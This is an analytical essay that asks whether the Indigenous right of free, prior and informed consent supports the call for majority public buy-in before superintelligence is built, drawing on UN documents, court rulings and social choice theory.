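# Indigenous Consent, Majority Approval and the Decision to Build Superintelligence

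## Two demands for consent

Free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) is a standard in international human rights law. Under it, an Indigenous people agrees to or refuses a measure affecting it, without pressure, before the decision, and knowing the consequences. Disputes about FPIC have mostly concerned land, including mines, dams, waste and relocation. Since October 2025, campaigners have made a similar-sounding demand about artificial intelligence. They want a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, until, among other conditions, the public strongly supports lifting it. People usually read this as a demand for majority approval, where a proposal passes if more than half of those counted support it.

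Both demands can be read as saying that nobody should impose something momentous on people who have not agreed to it. Whether the older norm of Indigenous consent supports the newer demand for majority approval of superintelligence depends on what each requires.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The newer text is the Future of Life Institute's short *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" and set two conditions for lifting it. Scientists must broadly agree that development will be safe and controllable, and there must be "strong public buy-in". A preamble lists their worries, which range from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to human extinction. The drafters gave no threshold for "strong", did not specify which public they meant, and appointed nobody to judge when either condition holds.

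The Future of Life Institute is a think tank, founded in 2014, that works on large-scale risks from technology. The Statement launched on 22 October 2025, as the institute's newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* confirms, although the institute's press release now carries a date in March 2026. The newsletter put the count at almost 65,000 signatures within the month. By late July 2026, the latest count available, the total had reached 71,390, including 5,000 from a matching petition by the campaign group Ekō. The early signatories were an odd mixture that included the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, Steve Bannon from the American right, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security advisor.

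Both conditions have to hold. Even if every scientist agreed that superintelligence was safe, the ban would stay until the public wanted it lifted. The buy-in condition is therefore a demand for consent, separate from the demand for safety, though not all the signatories seem to give it the same weight. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes several of them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described the Statement as "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures", which omits buy-in. Bengio asked for both a scientific answer on how to build systems that cannot harm people and "a much stronger say" for the public.

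Hardin also complained that technology companies are going ahead without "broad public consent". The organisers themselves therefore treat buy-in as a kind of consent, so the comparison with FPIC follows from their own language. They also published a national poll of Americans alongside the Statement, which suggests that they think buy-in is measured by counting individuals. In the release, Hardin mistakenly defined superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, where the Statement has "essentially all". What the public would be consenting to depends on which definition it is given.

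The demand has since spread. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which trade unions, religious groups and AI safety organisations have endorsed, repeats both conditions almost word for word. It also states more broadly that decisions about AI's role in transforming work, society and civic life need "democratic support, not unilateral corporate or government decree".

### What free, prior and informed consent requires

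The older text, the United Nations (2007) Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, is a resolution of the UN General Assembly, not a treaty. The Assembly adopted it on 13 September 2007 and proclaimed it "a standard of achievement". FPIC rests chiefly on article 3, which recognises Indigenous peoples' right to self-determination, meaning the right to decide their own political status and their economic, social and cultural development.

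The drafters used the phrase "free, prior and informed consent" in several articles without defining it. Eleven years later, the UN Human Rights Council's Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples gave a fuller official explanation, word by word, in its study *Free, prior and informed consent* (2018).

"Free" consent is given without threats, manipulation or harassment. A government may not use the talks to restrict a people's access to existing public services. The people chooses its representatives under its own laws and customs, and helps decide the timetable, place and method of the talks. It should not feel compelled to take part or to continue.

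"Prior" means before any other decision that allows the proposal to proceed. The experts want talks to begin while a project is still being designed, because a people has little left to decide if it first hears of a mine after the access road has been routed. The people also needs time to absorb the information and follow its own procedures.

For consent to be informed, the people should learn the nature, size, pace, reversibility and scope of the project, the reasons for it, the areas it would touch, its likely social, environmental and cultural effects, all potential harms, and any compensation or share of the benefits. The information has to be accurate and in a language they understand. If the material is technical, their institutions should have the resources to deal with it without losing their independence.

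"Consent", finally, is an explicit statement of agreement. The experts draw on James Anaya, a former UN special rapporteur on the rights of Indigenous peoples, who argued that consent in this setting is more than a "yes" to a predetermined decision. A people can reply with a different proposal. It must also have the chance to consent to each relevant part of a project, including its separate phases, because a general yes at the outset does not meet the standard. The parties should also agree on when to review and renew consent.

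The Statement on Superintelligence clearly matches only one of these four words, "prior", because its ban on development holds until there is public buy-in. It does not require that the public be free of pressure or know what it is agreeing to. The condition about scientific consensus may go some way towards "informed", but scientists could reach a consensus that most voters never hear about. The Statement also does not provide for review after the ban is lifted.

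The strength of FPIC varies between articles of the United Nations Declaration. The wording is firmest on relocation and hazardous materials. Article 10 says "No relocation shall take place without" the people's consent, and article 29 has a similar rule for storing or disposing of hazardous materials on their land. Articles 19 and 32 cover much more, including laws, administrative measures and any project affecting a people's lands or resources, but they require states to consult and cooperate in good faith "in order to obtain" consent, which is arguably a weaker duty. Articles 11 and 28 give a right to redress for cultural property and land taken without consent. Article 30 allows a state to conduct military activities on a people's land without their agreement where "a relevant public interest" justifies it. The drafters did not write a similar exception into article 10 or article 29,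 though a general clause on limits, in article 46, applies to the whole Declaration.

An earlier instrument has more legal force but requires less. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards, adopted Convention 169 on Indigenous and tribal peoples in 1989, and it binds the states that ratify it. Article 6, as reproduced by the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights (ACHPR, 2021), requires governments to consult these peoples about legislative or administrative measures that may affect them directly, with "the objective of achieving agreement or consent to the proposed measures". A government that consults properly and in good faith but fails to reach agreement has still complied with article 6. Article 16 does require free and informed consent to relocation, subject to exceptions. Anyone who appeals to "Indigenous consent in international law"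 therefore has to choose between a binding duty to seek agreement and a stronger standard that is not itself a treaty obligation.

### Three questions for any consent rule

Two rules can both use the word "consent" but have little else in common. Most of the differences concern who holds the right to consent, against whom they hold it, and what happens after they refuse.

The right to FPIC belongs to a people, which in law means a group with collective rights, not just individuals with something in common. The UN Human Rights Council study stresses that individual members of a community can neither hold the right nor exercise it. A single villager, for example, can neither refuse nor agree to a pipeline on the people's behalf. The people decides through its own institutions, which need not hold a vote. The right depends on whether a measure affects the people, whatever the people's size.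 The study includes measures that apply to the whole of society, provided they affect Indigenous peoples "in ways not felt by others".

In the Statement, the holder is "the public", but it is unclear who that includes. The institute polled Americans, who make up roughly 4 percent of humanity. In the release that Hardin wrote, its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, then said that AI developers had never asked "humanity" whether their plans were acceptable, and that the institute had. An online petition, *We Did Not Consent*, is written on behalf of the "citizens of Earth" and calls for a halt to the development of human-level AI "until humanity agrees". A national majority, a majority in every country and a majority of the world's population are three different tests, and a proposal could easily pass one and fail the others.

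FPIC primarily binds states. Article 19 and the second paragraph of article 32 both begin "States shall consult and cooperate in good faith", and the state in which the people lives normally owes the duty. FPIC applies to companies only indirectly. The UN Global Compact, an initiative for businesses, gives its members non-binding advice not to go ahead with a project once an Indigenous people has withheld consent.

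The Statement is not addressed to anyone in particular. Companies build the systems, and governments would presumably have to impose the ban, so requiring public buy-in limits both. A company in one country could build a superintelligence that affects everyone. If "the public" means the world's public, the government that licensed the work would owe a duty to billions of people who are not its citizens and cannot vote it out. FPIC offers little help with this problem because it mostly governs relations between a people and the state where they live.

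On paper, the human rights norm is less strict about refusal than the Statement. A state that proceeds after an Indigenous people has refused enters what the UN Human Rights Council study calls "a legal grey area". Courts may review its decision, and it bears the burden of showing that its reasons were good enough, which they sometimes will be. A refusal may also be provisional, because the process was defective or because the people wants different terms. Under the Statement, a public that withholds its support keeps the ban in place, with no time limit and no exception for compelling national interests. But that protection belongs only to the public as a whole. If the public approves and a tenth of it objects, the objectors' refusal has no effect.

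### The puzzle

Suppose nine million of a country's ten million people want a dam whose reservoir would flood the valley of an Indigenous people of five thousand and force them to move. Under FPIC, the dam needs the consent of the five thousand, however many others want it. Now suppose scientists agree that superintelligence is safe, and nine million people in the same country approve of building it. On the ordinary reading, that is strong public buy-in, so the ban can be lifted and the remaining million cannot prevent it. If a majority opposed either project, a requirement of majority approval would be enough to stop it, and FPIC would not be needed. FPIC makes a difference only when the majority has approved, which is when the buy-in condition stops protecting anyone. It is therefore a strange precedent for a rule of majority approval.

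Nobody seems to have published a sustained case for FPIC as a model for consent to superintelligence, so the comparison has to be pieced together from separate sources. Writers on AI have borrowed the language of consent from elsewhere. TDWI's *Should AI Require Societal Informed Consent?* (2023), an article in a trade publication, starts from consent forms and contracts. The buyer of a self-driving car signs papers, but a bystander hit by the car never signed anything. This complaint is fair, but it is made on behalf of individuals, and taken literally it would give every pedestrian a veto (the power to stop a proposal, whatever others want).

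The closest thing to a general theory comes from social choice, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy et al., 2026) examines which options a society should consent to, given what each voter finds acceptable. It separates two requirements that the phrase "public buy-in" combines. "Sufficient support" means that enough voters approve of an option. The paper leaves the threshold open and suggests that some settings might require 90 percent approval and others only 40. "Minority protection" means that an option should not pass if it disproportionately harms a minority, however many people approve of it. A rule can meet the first requirement but not the second, because counting approvals does not show whether the objections are mild and scattered or serious and shared by one group.

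Their basic rule for minorities lets a group block an option if every member disapproves of it and ranks it low enough. If the group makes up a share *s* of the voters, its members must all prefer more than 1 − *s* of the available options to the one they want to block. With five options, a group of just over a fifth can therefore block the one that all its members rank last. With only two, build or don't build, members can prefer at most half of the options to the one they oppose, so *s* must exceed one half and no minority can block either. Under FPIC, a people of five thousand has the same right as a people of five million, and it keeps that right when the only choice is yes or no.

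## Why Indigenous peoples have a right of consent

Free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) is supposed to protect a people of five thousand from a dam that nine million others want. An obvious explanation for the right is that small, distinct peoples need protection from national majorities, which would otherwise always outvote them. On this reading, a people that could win national votes would not need the right.

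UN bodies and officials give three justifications for free, prior and informed consent (FPIC). The first is that Indigenous peoples have a right to self-determination. The second is that states and settlers took their land on racist grounds and owe them a remedy. The third, and the only one that has much to do with voting, is that ordinary democracy tends to fail them. Most Indigenous peoples can appeal to all three, which makes it hard to see which matters most. It is easier to see in two unusual cases, where a people makes up most of its country's population or has fair representation in parliament.

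### Self-determination and treaties

The 2018 UN Human Rights Council study explains why FPIC rests on self-determination. In its modern form, that right came out of decolonisation, when subject nations reclaimed their autonomy and natural resources. A people does not control its own future if others can carry out plans for it without asking, or mislead it about what the plans involve. The study therefore argues that, even before the UN Declaration was drafted, self-determination included the freedom to refuse and the right to full information. On this account, FPIC applies an existing right to the circumstances of Indigenous peoples rather than creating a new one, and it matters most for land because decolonisation was so much about land.

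A people can have self-determination without independence. Lawyers distinguish its external side, which concerns a people's international status, from its internal side, which concerns its say in the political order where it lives. Erica-Irene Daes, who chaired the UN working group on the draft Declaration, emphasized the internal side. In *Explanatory note concerning the draft declaration on the rights of indigenous peoples*, Daes (1993) observed that Indigenous peoples, with few exceptions, did not help design the constitutions they live under. She wanted states to negotiate with them now, in what she called "belated State-building", so that they could join the state as distinct peoples on agreed terms and not merely as individual citizens.

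Some states had made agreements of this kind long before. The UN experts trace consent back to treaties between Indigenous peoples and governments, and cite two that mention it explicitly: the 1868 Treaty of Fort Laramie, between the United States and the Oceti Sakowin (Sioux), and Treaty No. 6 of 1876, between the British Crown and the Cree and other nations. The parties to a treaty agree as political communities, regardless of size, so Treaty No. 6 was not put to a combined vote of the Cree and Queen Victoria's other subjects. Researchers at the Canadian institute IRPP similarly read FPIC as a call to recognise Indigenous peoples as "full and equal governing partners" in decisions about their traditional lands.

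Treaties are an incomplete foundation for this right, though. Many peoples never signed one, and those that did often negotiated under colonial pressure with governments that later broke the agreements. Treaties serve better as evidence that states once dealt with these peoples as political communities able to make binding agreements, a power the UN experts call "inherent".

Some legal scholars doubt that this kind of argument can support the Declaration. *Conceptualizing the Authority of the Sovereign State over Indigenous Peoples* (2013) rejects "Indigenous sovereignty" as the basis, because European thinkers developed the idea of sovereignty by contrast with a state of nature that they imagined in the Americas. It draws instead on the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held, roughly, that an authority is legitimate if people better follow the reasons that already apply to them by obeying its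 directives than by deciding for themselves. A national parliament might well fail that test when it legislates about a people's sacred sites or reindeer herding, however large the majority behind it.

### Discrimination and dispossession

*General Recommendation 23, Rights of indigenous peoples* (1997) is a clear early source for the remedial justification, predating the Declaration by ten years. It was issued by the UN Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination, which monitors the international treaty against racial discrimination. The committee noted that Indigenous peoples in many regions had lost land and resources to "colonists, commercial companies and State enterprises", which put their culture and identity at risk. It called on states to return land taken or used without the people's free and informed consent. A state may offer compensation instead only where returning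 the land is factually impossible, and that compensation should take the form of land as far as possible.

In the same document, the committee asked states not to make decisions directly relating to Indigenous peoples' rights and interests without their informed consent. The 2018 UN Human Rights Council study connects this requirement to racism. Under the Doctrine of Discovery and other doctrines of conquest, colonial powers regarded Indigenous peoples as inferior beings who could neither own land nor decide their own futures. Deciding for them without asking was therefore part of the discrimination, as well as a means of taking their land. Requiring consent reverses both assumptions because it recognises that Indigenous peoples can own land and are competent to refuse.

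The experts also list the purposes of FPIC, all of which involve repairing harm. FPIC should give Indigenous peoples back control of their lands and resources, help restore their cultural integrity, and correct the imbalance of power between them and states. Their cultural integrity has suffered partly because outsiders still hold heritage and human remains that they took without consent.

But a remedy normally ends once the wrongdoer has repaired the wrong, and FPIC does not seem to end that way. The UN Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination's *General recommendation No. 32* (2009) deals with "special measures", such as affirmative action in employment or education, which help disadvantaged groups to catch up. The committee insists that these measures stop once they have achieved lasting equality. It distinguishes them from the rights of Indigenous peoples, including rights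 to land they have traditionally occupied, which it regards as permanent. It also distinguishes Indigenous peoples' rights from the "separate rights" for racial groups that the treaty forbids, a phrase that recalls apartheid.

The committee does not mention FPIC in that passage. Still, if a people's right to its land is permanent, its right to refuse a mine there presumably is too. Past injustice is a good reason for states to restore the control they took away, but a weaker reason for the right of consent to continue after they have returned the land and ended the discrimination. The UN experts seem to recognise this, because they describe the Declaration as a combination of remedial rights and "ongoing rights".

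### Where ordinary democracy fails

James Anaya, the former special rapporteur, gave the justification closest to the shield reading. In *Analysis of the duty of States to consult with indigenous peoples*, Anaya (2009) wrote that states should generally make decisions through democratic processes that adequately represent the public's interests, and that it often helps to notify the public of a proposal and let people comment. But he held that decisions affecting the particular interests of Indigenous peoples call for a special procedure.

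He gave two reasons for the exception. The first is that Indigenous peoples' interests are unusual because they arise from distinctive cultures and histories. The second, and the only one that concerns democratic failure, is that normal democratic processes "usually do not work adequately" for Indigenous peoples, whom politics typically marginalizes.

Anaya considered the exception compatible with democracy. He derived the duty to consult from self-determination, democracy and popular sovereignty, which all oppose "government by imposition". On this view, a parliament that imposes a law on an Indigenous people without consulting them violates the principle that gives the parliament its authority.

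The claim about democratic failure is empirical, as the words "usually" and "typically" show. Daes blamed exclusion by law or force in some countries, and language, poverty and the prejudices of neighbours in many others. The 2018 study adds poor access to education and difficulty obtaining citizenship or identity documents. A determined government could remove most of these obstacles without asking for anyone's consent, by registering voters, translating bills and prosecuting discrimination.

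Anaya's complaint was mainly about peoples who are ignored in politics, but a people can be outvoted without being ignored. A people of five thousand in a country of ten million makes up 0.05 percent of the population, so its proportional share of a 200-seat parliament is a tenth of a seat. Even if the constitution gave it one whole seat, ten times its share, it could still lose 199 to 1.

Anaya also made a practical argument. He warned that even government programmes meant to benefit Indigenous peoples can fail without their early "buy-in" (a term the campaigners also use), and that anger over poor consultation has sometimes turned violent. This is sensible advice, but it applies to anyone whose cooperation a programme needs, so it cannot explain a right that belongs to Indigenous peoples in particular.

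### Effects that others do not feel

Almost every law affects Indigenous peoples along with everyone else, and Anaya thought it unrealistic to require special consultation about each one. His test, which the 2018 study repeats, is whether a measure affects Indigenous peoples in ways that it does not affect others. He called this a differentiated effect, which occurs when a decision touches interests or conditions particular to them.

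His example was legislation on land. Suppose a parliament requires every plot to have a registered individual owner within five years, after which unregistered land passes to the state. The same rule applies to everyone. A farmer with a deed fills in a form and pays a fee. An Indigenous people that holds its hunting grounds in common under its own customary law has no individual owner to register, so it must either divide the land among its members or lose it. Because the law affects this people in a way it does not affect the farmer, the state has to consult them before passing it.

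A general sales tax would not normally trigger the duty, because Indigenous and other shoppers pay it alike. A fuel tax is harder to classify. An Indigenous people that lives far upriver and depends on motorboats would pay more than most, but so would any other remote village. Anaya's test concerns interests particular to Indigenous peoples, so paying more of a tax that everyone pays is probably not enough to trigger the duty.

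*Pre-Legislative Indigenous Consultation* (Guapizaca Jiménez, 2026) describes how Ecuador's environment ministry declared the forest of Triángulo de Cuembí a protected area in May 2010, banned people from using it and authorised soldiers to guard it. At least 23 Kichwa communities had lived there for centuries. To most Ecuadorians the decree was a distant conservation measure, but it outlawed the hunting, fishing, small-scale farming and wood gathering that gave the Kichwa their food, building materials and income. Ten years later the country's Constitutional Court ruled that the decree had violated the communities' property rights and that the government should have consulted them first. Guapizaca Jiménez calls the ruling rare, because most states accept a duty to consult only for particular projects, such as mines, and neglect it when they make general rules.

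Governments have an incentive to read the test narrowly. Some have argued that they need to consult only where national law already recognises the land as Indigenous, which would let a state escape the duty by withholding recognition. Anaya rejected this argument and held that a people's particular interests are enough to require consultation, even without legal title. The UN Human Rights Council study goes further and treats the people's own view as the starting point for deciding whether a measure affects them, since they may see harms that officials miss.

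A differentiated effect is enough to require consultation, but the study requires consent only for more serious effects, such as a significant, direct impact on a people's lives or land. Whether the people can then stop the measure outright is a separate, much disputed question.

Anaya's test also does not depend on how the people voted, or on whether there was a vote. The Kichwa had the same claim against a ministerial decree as they would have had against a law that parliament passed unanimously.

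### An Indigenous people in the majority

Bolivia is the usual example of a country with an Indigenous majority, but the share of people aged 15 and over who identified with an Indigenous people fell from about 62 percent in the 2001 census to about 41 percent in 2012. They belonged to dozens of peoples, and neither the Quechua nor the Aymara, the two largest, formed a majority alone. A small people in the Bolivian lowlands can therefore be outvoted by other Indigenous peoples, so FPIC is not only for use against non-Indigenous governments. In 2010, as the 2018 study notes, Bolivia's constitutional court recognised that some measures require a people's consent. The next year, lowland peoples marched on La Paz to stop a highway that Evo Morales, the country's first Indigenous president, wanted to build through their territory.

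A simpler case is an imaginary country where a single Indigenous people makes up 60 percent of the population, votes freely and holds 60 of the 100 seats in parliament. The argument from democratic failure is now much weaker, because this people can usually win. (Numbers alone would not be enough. Black South Africans were a large majority under apartheid and had no say in the national parliament.)

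The argument from dispossession does not depend on whether an Indigenous people is a minority. Winning an election does not by itself return ancestral land that a foreign company still holds. It may well allow the people to pass a law that returns the land, and once that law takes effect, this reason for free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) also loses much of its force.

If the right of consent rests on self-determination, a people keeps it whatever its size. In a 1996 working paper for the United Nations, Daes wrote that a group would not stop being Indigenous if measures to realise its rights ended its subordinate position. She listed an experience of subjugation or discrimination among the factors relevant to Indigenous status, "whether or not these conditions persist". She added that an older ILO convention based special rights on a people's history as a distinct society and did not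 use evidence of oppression as a criterion.

FPIC adds a protection even where an Indigenous people holds most of the seats in parliament, because parliament can still approve a project that most of that people's members oppose. Suppose the people holds 60 of 100 seats, and parliament votes on a dam in the people's valley. If all 40 of the other members and 11 of the people's members vote for the dam, it passes by 51 votes to 49, although more than four-fifths of the people's members voted against it. The Declaration also requires states to deal with Indigenous peoples through their own representative institutions, and a national parliament is normally not one of those.

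Majority status also depends on where the boundary lies. Daes used Greenland to illustrate her idea of belated state-building. Its Inuit are a large majority on the island but a tiny minority in the Kingdom of Denmark. A theory that gave them a right of consent only as a majority or only as a minority would need a reason for giving the boundary so much weight.

### An Indigenous people with fair representation

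A separate right of consent is harder to justify where Indigenous peoples are fairly represented, and UN documents differ on this point. Daes wrote in a UN working paper that a state may satisfy self-determination where a people has an effective voice in democratic government, through its own representatives, and suffers no disadvantage or discrimination. Taken alone, this suggests that good enough representation could replace a separate right of consent.

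In a single sentence of its 1997 recommendation, the UN Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination asked that Indigenous peoples have equal rights to effective participation in public life and that no decisions directly relating to their rights be taken without their informed consent. The committee would have had little need to add the second requirement if participation made consent unnecessary. Similarly, Article 5 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples gives them a right to keep their own political institutions as well as a right to take a full part in the life of the state "if they so choose". Seats in a national parliament secure only the right to take part in the state.

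Daes's position is probably closer to this than it looks. She wanted peoples to negotiate their place in the state, so representation satisfies self-determination most clearly when the people has agreed to it. A people could choose to give up a separate right to approve national laws in exchange for guaranteed seats and control over its own schools and forests. But if a state created the seats on its own initiative and then announced that FPIC no longer applied, it would be repeating what Daes objected to in the original constitutions.

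The argument from democratic failure depends on what counts as failure. If nobody in the capital listens to Indigenous peoples, fair representation could fix that. But proportional seats would barely help a people that others can outvote on matters that chiefly concern it, since it would still have one vote against 199. Representation also does not address Anaya's other reason. A land law that ignores communal ownership still affects an Indigenous people in a way it does not affect others, even if the people's representative was heard in the debate.

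In Norway, the Sami, the Indigenous people of northern Scandinavia, have their own elected parliament, separate from the national one. In a case brought by a Sami man named Jovsset Ánte Iversen Sara, Norway's Supreme Court cited the Sami Parliament's participation in support of its decision, even though the authorities had not obtained consent. The UN experts worry that rulings like this will discourage Indigenous peoples from taking part. A people might do better to stay away if it expects courts to count its participation in the state's favour.

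### How far the shield reading is right

The shield reading describes fairly accurately what FPIC does in democracies. Elected governments usually claim to act for the majority when they override an Indigenous people, and Guapizaca Jiménez argues that states use this idea of representative democracy to treat Indigenous participation in lawmaking as optional. He describes FPIC as having a protective function, which guards a people's authority over its own affairs, and a participatory function, which gives the people a part in national decisions that directly affect it. The shield metaphor fits the participatory function less well, because taking part in lawmaking involves more than protection.

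The reading is less accurate about who the threat is. FPIC protects a people from anyone who would decide for it without asking, and a national majority is only one such party. The racial discrimination committee lists colonists, companies and state enterprises among those who took Indigenous land, and they seldom needed a local majority to do so. The "indigenous populations" that the colonial powers promised to protect at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85 were Africans under colonial rule, who vastly outnumbered the colonisers. *Mitigating State Sovereignty* (Anaya and Puig, 2017) describes consultation as a safeguard against decisions by businesses as well as governments.

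The main problem with reading free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) as a shield against the majority is that this doesn't explain why the right exists. *Study and advice on free, prior and informed consent* (Canadian Friends Service Committee, 2018) is a joint statement to the UN's experts, signed by groups including the Assembly of First Nations and the Grand Council of the Crees. It calls FPIC an expression of Indigenous peoples' inherent right of self-determination, and also a form of protection that entrenched colonialism and racism have made necessary. The need for protection can change with politics, but the right of self-determination does not, so a people could win every election and still have a claim to FPIC. Losing every election would not give a political party the same claim.

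## Whether an Indigenous people can stop a project

Governments sometimes go ahead with projects after Indigenous peoples have refused consent. The UN Declaration does not use the word "veto", and lawyers, governments and Indigenous organisations still disagree about whether it gives Indigenous peoples one. The dispute matters to anyone who wants to apply the Indigenous right of consent to superintelligence, because it concerns how much power that right gives to people who refuse.

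### The argument over a veto

Anaya denied that article 19 of the Declaration gives Indigenous peoples a general "veto power" over decisions that may affect them. In his reading, consent is the aim of consultation. The state must negotiate before it decides and try in earnest to reach agreement, but it does not always have to succeed. He also expected Indigenous peoples to seek consensus in good faith and avoid "inflexible positions" on measures that serve a legitimate public interest.

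Anaya accepted that an Indigenous people can stop some projects, but not every measure that affects it, because the weight of a refusal depends on what is at stake. The state may go ahead with a minor measure if it has made a real effort to get consent. If a measure would have a "significant, direct impact" on a people's lives or territories, there is a strong presumption against going ahead without consent, and in certain contexts this presumption "may harden into a prohibition". New paperwork for a customary fishery would presumably be among the least serious measures, and an open-pit mine in the middle of a hunting territory among the most serious.

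Many Indigenous organisations and some legal scholars think this concedes too much to states. A surgeon who operates after the patient has refused violates the patient's right of consent, however long they discussed the operation beforehand. By the same reasoning, if a government can ignore a people's refusal, the people has only a right to be consulted. Lance Haymond, the chief of Kebaowek First Nation in Quebec, has said that when governments make decisions about his people's lands and waters without their consent, "reconciliation remains an empty promise" (quoted in First Peoples Law 2026).

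Another argument for a veto is that it would give a people bargaining power. If a ministry and a mining company know they can start digging after eighteen months of good-faith talks, whether or not the people agrees, they have little reason to offer much. The people knows this too, and may settle for a road and some jobs because the likely alternative is a mine without either. If it could refuse, it could hold out for a different site. Anaya wanted talks to end in real agreement, but that may only happen if the weaker side has the power to refuse, which he was reluctant to give it. His best answer is probably the presumption against proceeding without consent. When the stakes are high, a state cannot count on a court letting it proceed, so it has a reason to bargain seriously.

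The UN Human Rights Council study of 2018 gives no yes-or-no answer on whether an Indigenous people can stop a project. Its experts complain that arguments about a "veto" mostly undermine the legitimacy of free, prior and informed consent (FPIC), and they instead describe why a people might refuse. A people may have concluded that a proposal is against its interests, and its refusal should then persuade the other party not to risk proceeding. It may also distrust the consultation, sometimes for good reason. The experts refer to numerous cases in which people who resisted "trap-like" offers of consultation faced harassment, arrest or even death. They add that a people living in voluntary isolation can express non-consent by avoiding outsiders, and that states should respect that decision.

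Some of this disagreement is about the meaning of "veto". The word can mean a power to stop a proposal for any reason, with no appeal. Few rights are that strong. A homeowner, for example, may have to sell to the state for a new railway. "Veto" can also mean a refusal that stands unless the government proves to a court that it has good enough reason to override it. Anaya's objections apply to the first kind of power but are compatible with the second, at least for serious measures. The UN experts also seem to accept the second, because they put the burden of proof on a state that proceeds after a refusal.

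### Projects that need consent

Anaya found that the Declaration requires states to obtain consent, not just seek it, in only two situations: when relocating Indigenous peoples (article 10) and when storing or disposing of hazardous materials on their lands (article 29).

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights extended the consent requirement to large development projects in *Saramaka People v. Suriname* (2007). The Saramaka descend from Africans who escaped slavery and settled in the forests of Suriname. They are not Indigenous to the region, but the court treated them as a tribal people with similar rights to their land. Suriname had let companies log and mine in their territory without their consent. The court ruled that Suriname could still grant some concessions, but it had to let the Saramaka participate effectively, give them a reasonable share of the benefits, and have the environmental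 and social effects assessed beforehand. For large-scale projects with "a major impact within Saramaka territory" (quoted in Anaya), it also had to obtain their free, prior and informed consent. Unlike the Declaration, the judgment was legally binding on Suriname.

Some national courts have drawn similar lines. According to the UN Human Rights Council study, the Constitutional Court of Colombia recognises three situations in which consent is mandatory:

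- a project would displace an Indigenous people;
- it would involve storing toxic waste;
- it would put the group's existence at risk.

Displacement and toxic waste are fairly easy to identify in advance. Whether a project threatens a group's existence is much more open to argument, because a people can keep its houses and still lose the river or forest its way of life depends on. The study also cites a 2014 ruling by the Supreme Court of Belize that the government had acted unlawfully by granting concessions without first obtaining consent.

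For other projects, the UN experts recommend a sliding scale, as Anaya did. They would consider a project's size, duration and long-term effects, including harm to a people's culture, and the effects of earlier encroachments. A tenth logging road might therefore need consent even though the first did not. For mines and oil wells within Indigenous territories, they cite a later report in which Anaya said consent is the general rule. The two sides of the veto dispute do not disagree much on that subject.

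Lenders can also give a refusal force. The International Finance Corporation, the arm of the World Bank that lends to private companies, has a standard on Indigenous peoples. According to the study, the standard requires FPIC for projects on land under traditional ownership or customary use, and for projects that significantly affect critical cultural heritage. A company may therefore lose its loan even if the government is willing to ignore a refusal.

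Article 10 and the Colombian court's rule on displacement would require the consent of the five thousand people in the valley before the imaginary dam could be built, and *Saramaka* very probably would too. A power line across the same valley is a harder case. If it crossed a corner of the territory and harmed no one's livelihood, the state might only have to seek consent, not obtain it. If it ran through a burial ground, the people would have a much stronger claim to stop it.

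### How a government can override a refusal

Even where a project needs consent, article 46 lets states limit the Declaration's rights if the limits are non-discriminatory, necessary and proportionate. The UN Human Rights Council study quotes Anaya's view that there is "no valid public objective" in mere commercial purpose, private gain or raising revenue. Its experts think states will often struggle to justify large development projects under article 46.

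The most detailed test comes from *Tsilhqot'in Nation v. British Columbia*, which the Supreme Court of Canada decided in 2014. The case began after the province licensed a company in 1983 to log land that the Tsilhqot'in regarded as their own. The court declared that they held Aboriginal title to about 1,750 square kilometres, which gives them the right to decide how the land is used. One passage of the UN study makes the judgment sound absolute, as if nobody could use title land without the people's consent. But the study also sets out how a government can override a refusal. The government has to prove all of the following:

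1. It has carried out its duties to the people, including the duty to consult them and, where appropriate, accommodate their concerns.
2. It is pursuing a compelling and substantial objective, from the people's perspective as well as that of the wider public.
3. Its action will not substantially deprive future generations of the people of the benefit of their land.
4. Its action is necessary and proportionate. The measure must actually serve the objective and go no further than it has to, and the expected benefits must outweigh the harm to the people.

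The province had argued that the logging would bring economic benefits and help stop a mountain pine beetle infestation. The trial judge found that the evidence supported neither claim, and the Supreme Court agreed. The province therefore failed to show a compelling objective, so the court did not need to ask whether the logging was proportionate.

A government that wants a project such as a mine for the sake of economic growth has a better chance under *Tsilhqot'in* than under Anaya's reading of article 46. The Canadian court repeated an earlier list of objectives that could in principle be compelling, which included mining, forestry, hydroelectric power and general economic development.

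Suppose the five thousand held Aboriginal title to their valley in Canada. The government could consult them carefully and might well persuade a court that nine million people need the electricity. But a reservoir would cover the valley for generations, so the government probably couldn't show that the people's descendants would still benefit from their land. It might be able to justify a power line if it could show that no reasonable alternative route would do less harm.

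If a state lawfully overrides a refusal, the UN experts still expect it to reduce the damage, compensate the people affected and share the benefits with them. They admit that it is hard to put a price on a sacred site.

### Canada since 2025

Canadian courts have rarely declared Aboriginal title. Where a people claims title but has not proved it, the government generally owes it a duty to consult and, where appropriate, to accommodate its concerns. The Supreme Court has long held that this duty does not give the people a veto. British Columbia passed a law on the UN Declaration in 2019, and the federal Parliament passed one in 2021. Two cases in 2025 tested whether these laws had added anything. The law firm Torys (2026) reported early that year that the courts in both cases had found the Declaration to be part of Canadian law without further legislation. By the end of the year, one of the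 two rulings had been overturned and the other was under appeal.

*Kebaowek First Nation v. Canadian Nuclear Laboratories* concerned hazardous waste, on which the Declaration takes its firmest position. In 2024 the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission approved a landfill for low-level radioactive waste at Chalk River, a nuclear research site in Ontario, on what Kebaowek describes as its traditional territory. Justice Julie Blackhawk of the Federal Court quashed the decision in February 2025. The local newspaper The Equity reported that she cited article 29 and ordered the company and the commission's staff to continue consulting Kebaowek in line with "the FPIC standard", with a deadline of 30 September 2026. But she did not say that Kebaowek could stop the landfill. *The Federal Court Finds That FPIC Is Not a Veto* (2025), a bulletin by the law firm Fasken, summarised her view of FPIC as a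 "right to a robust process".

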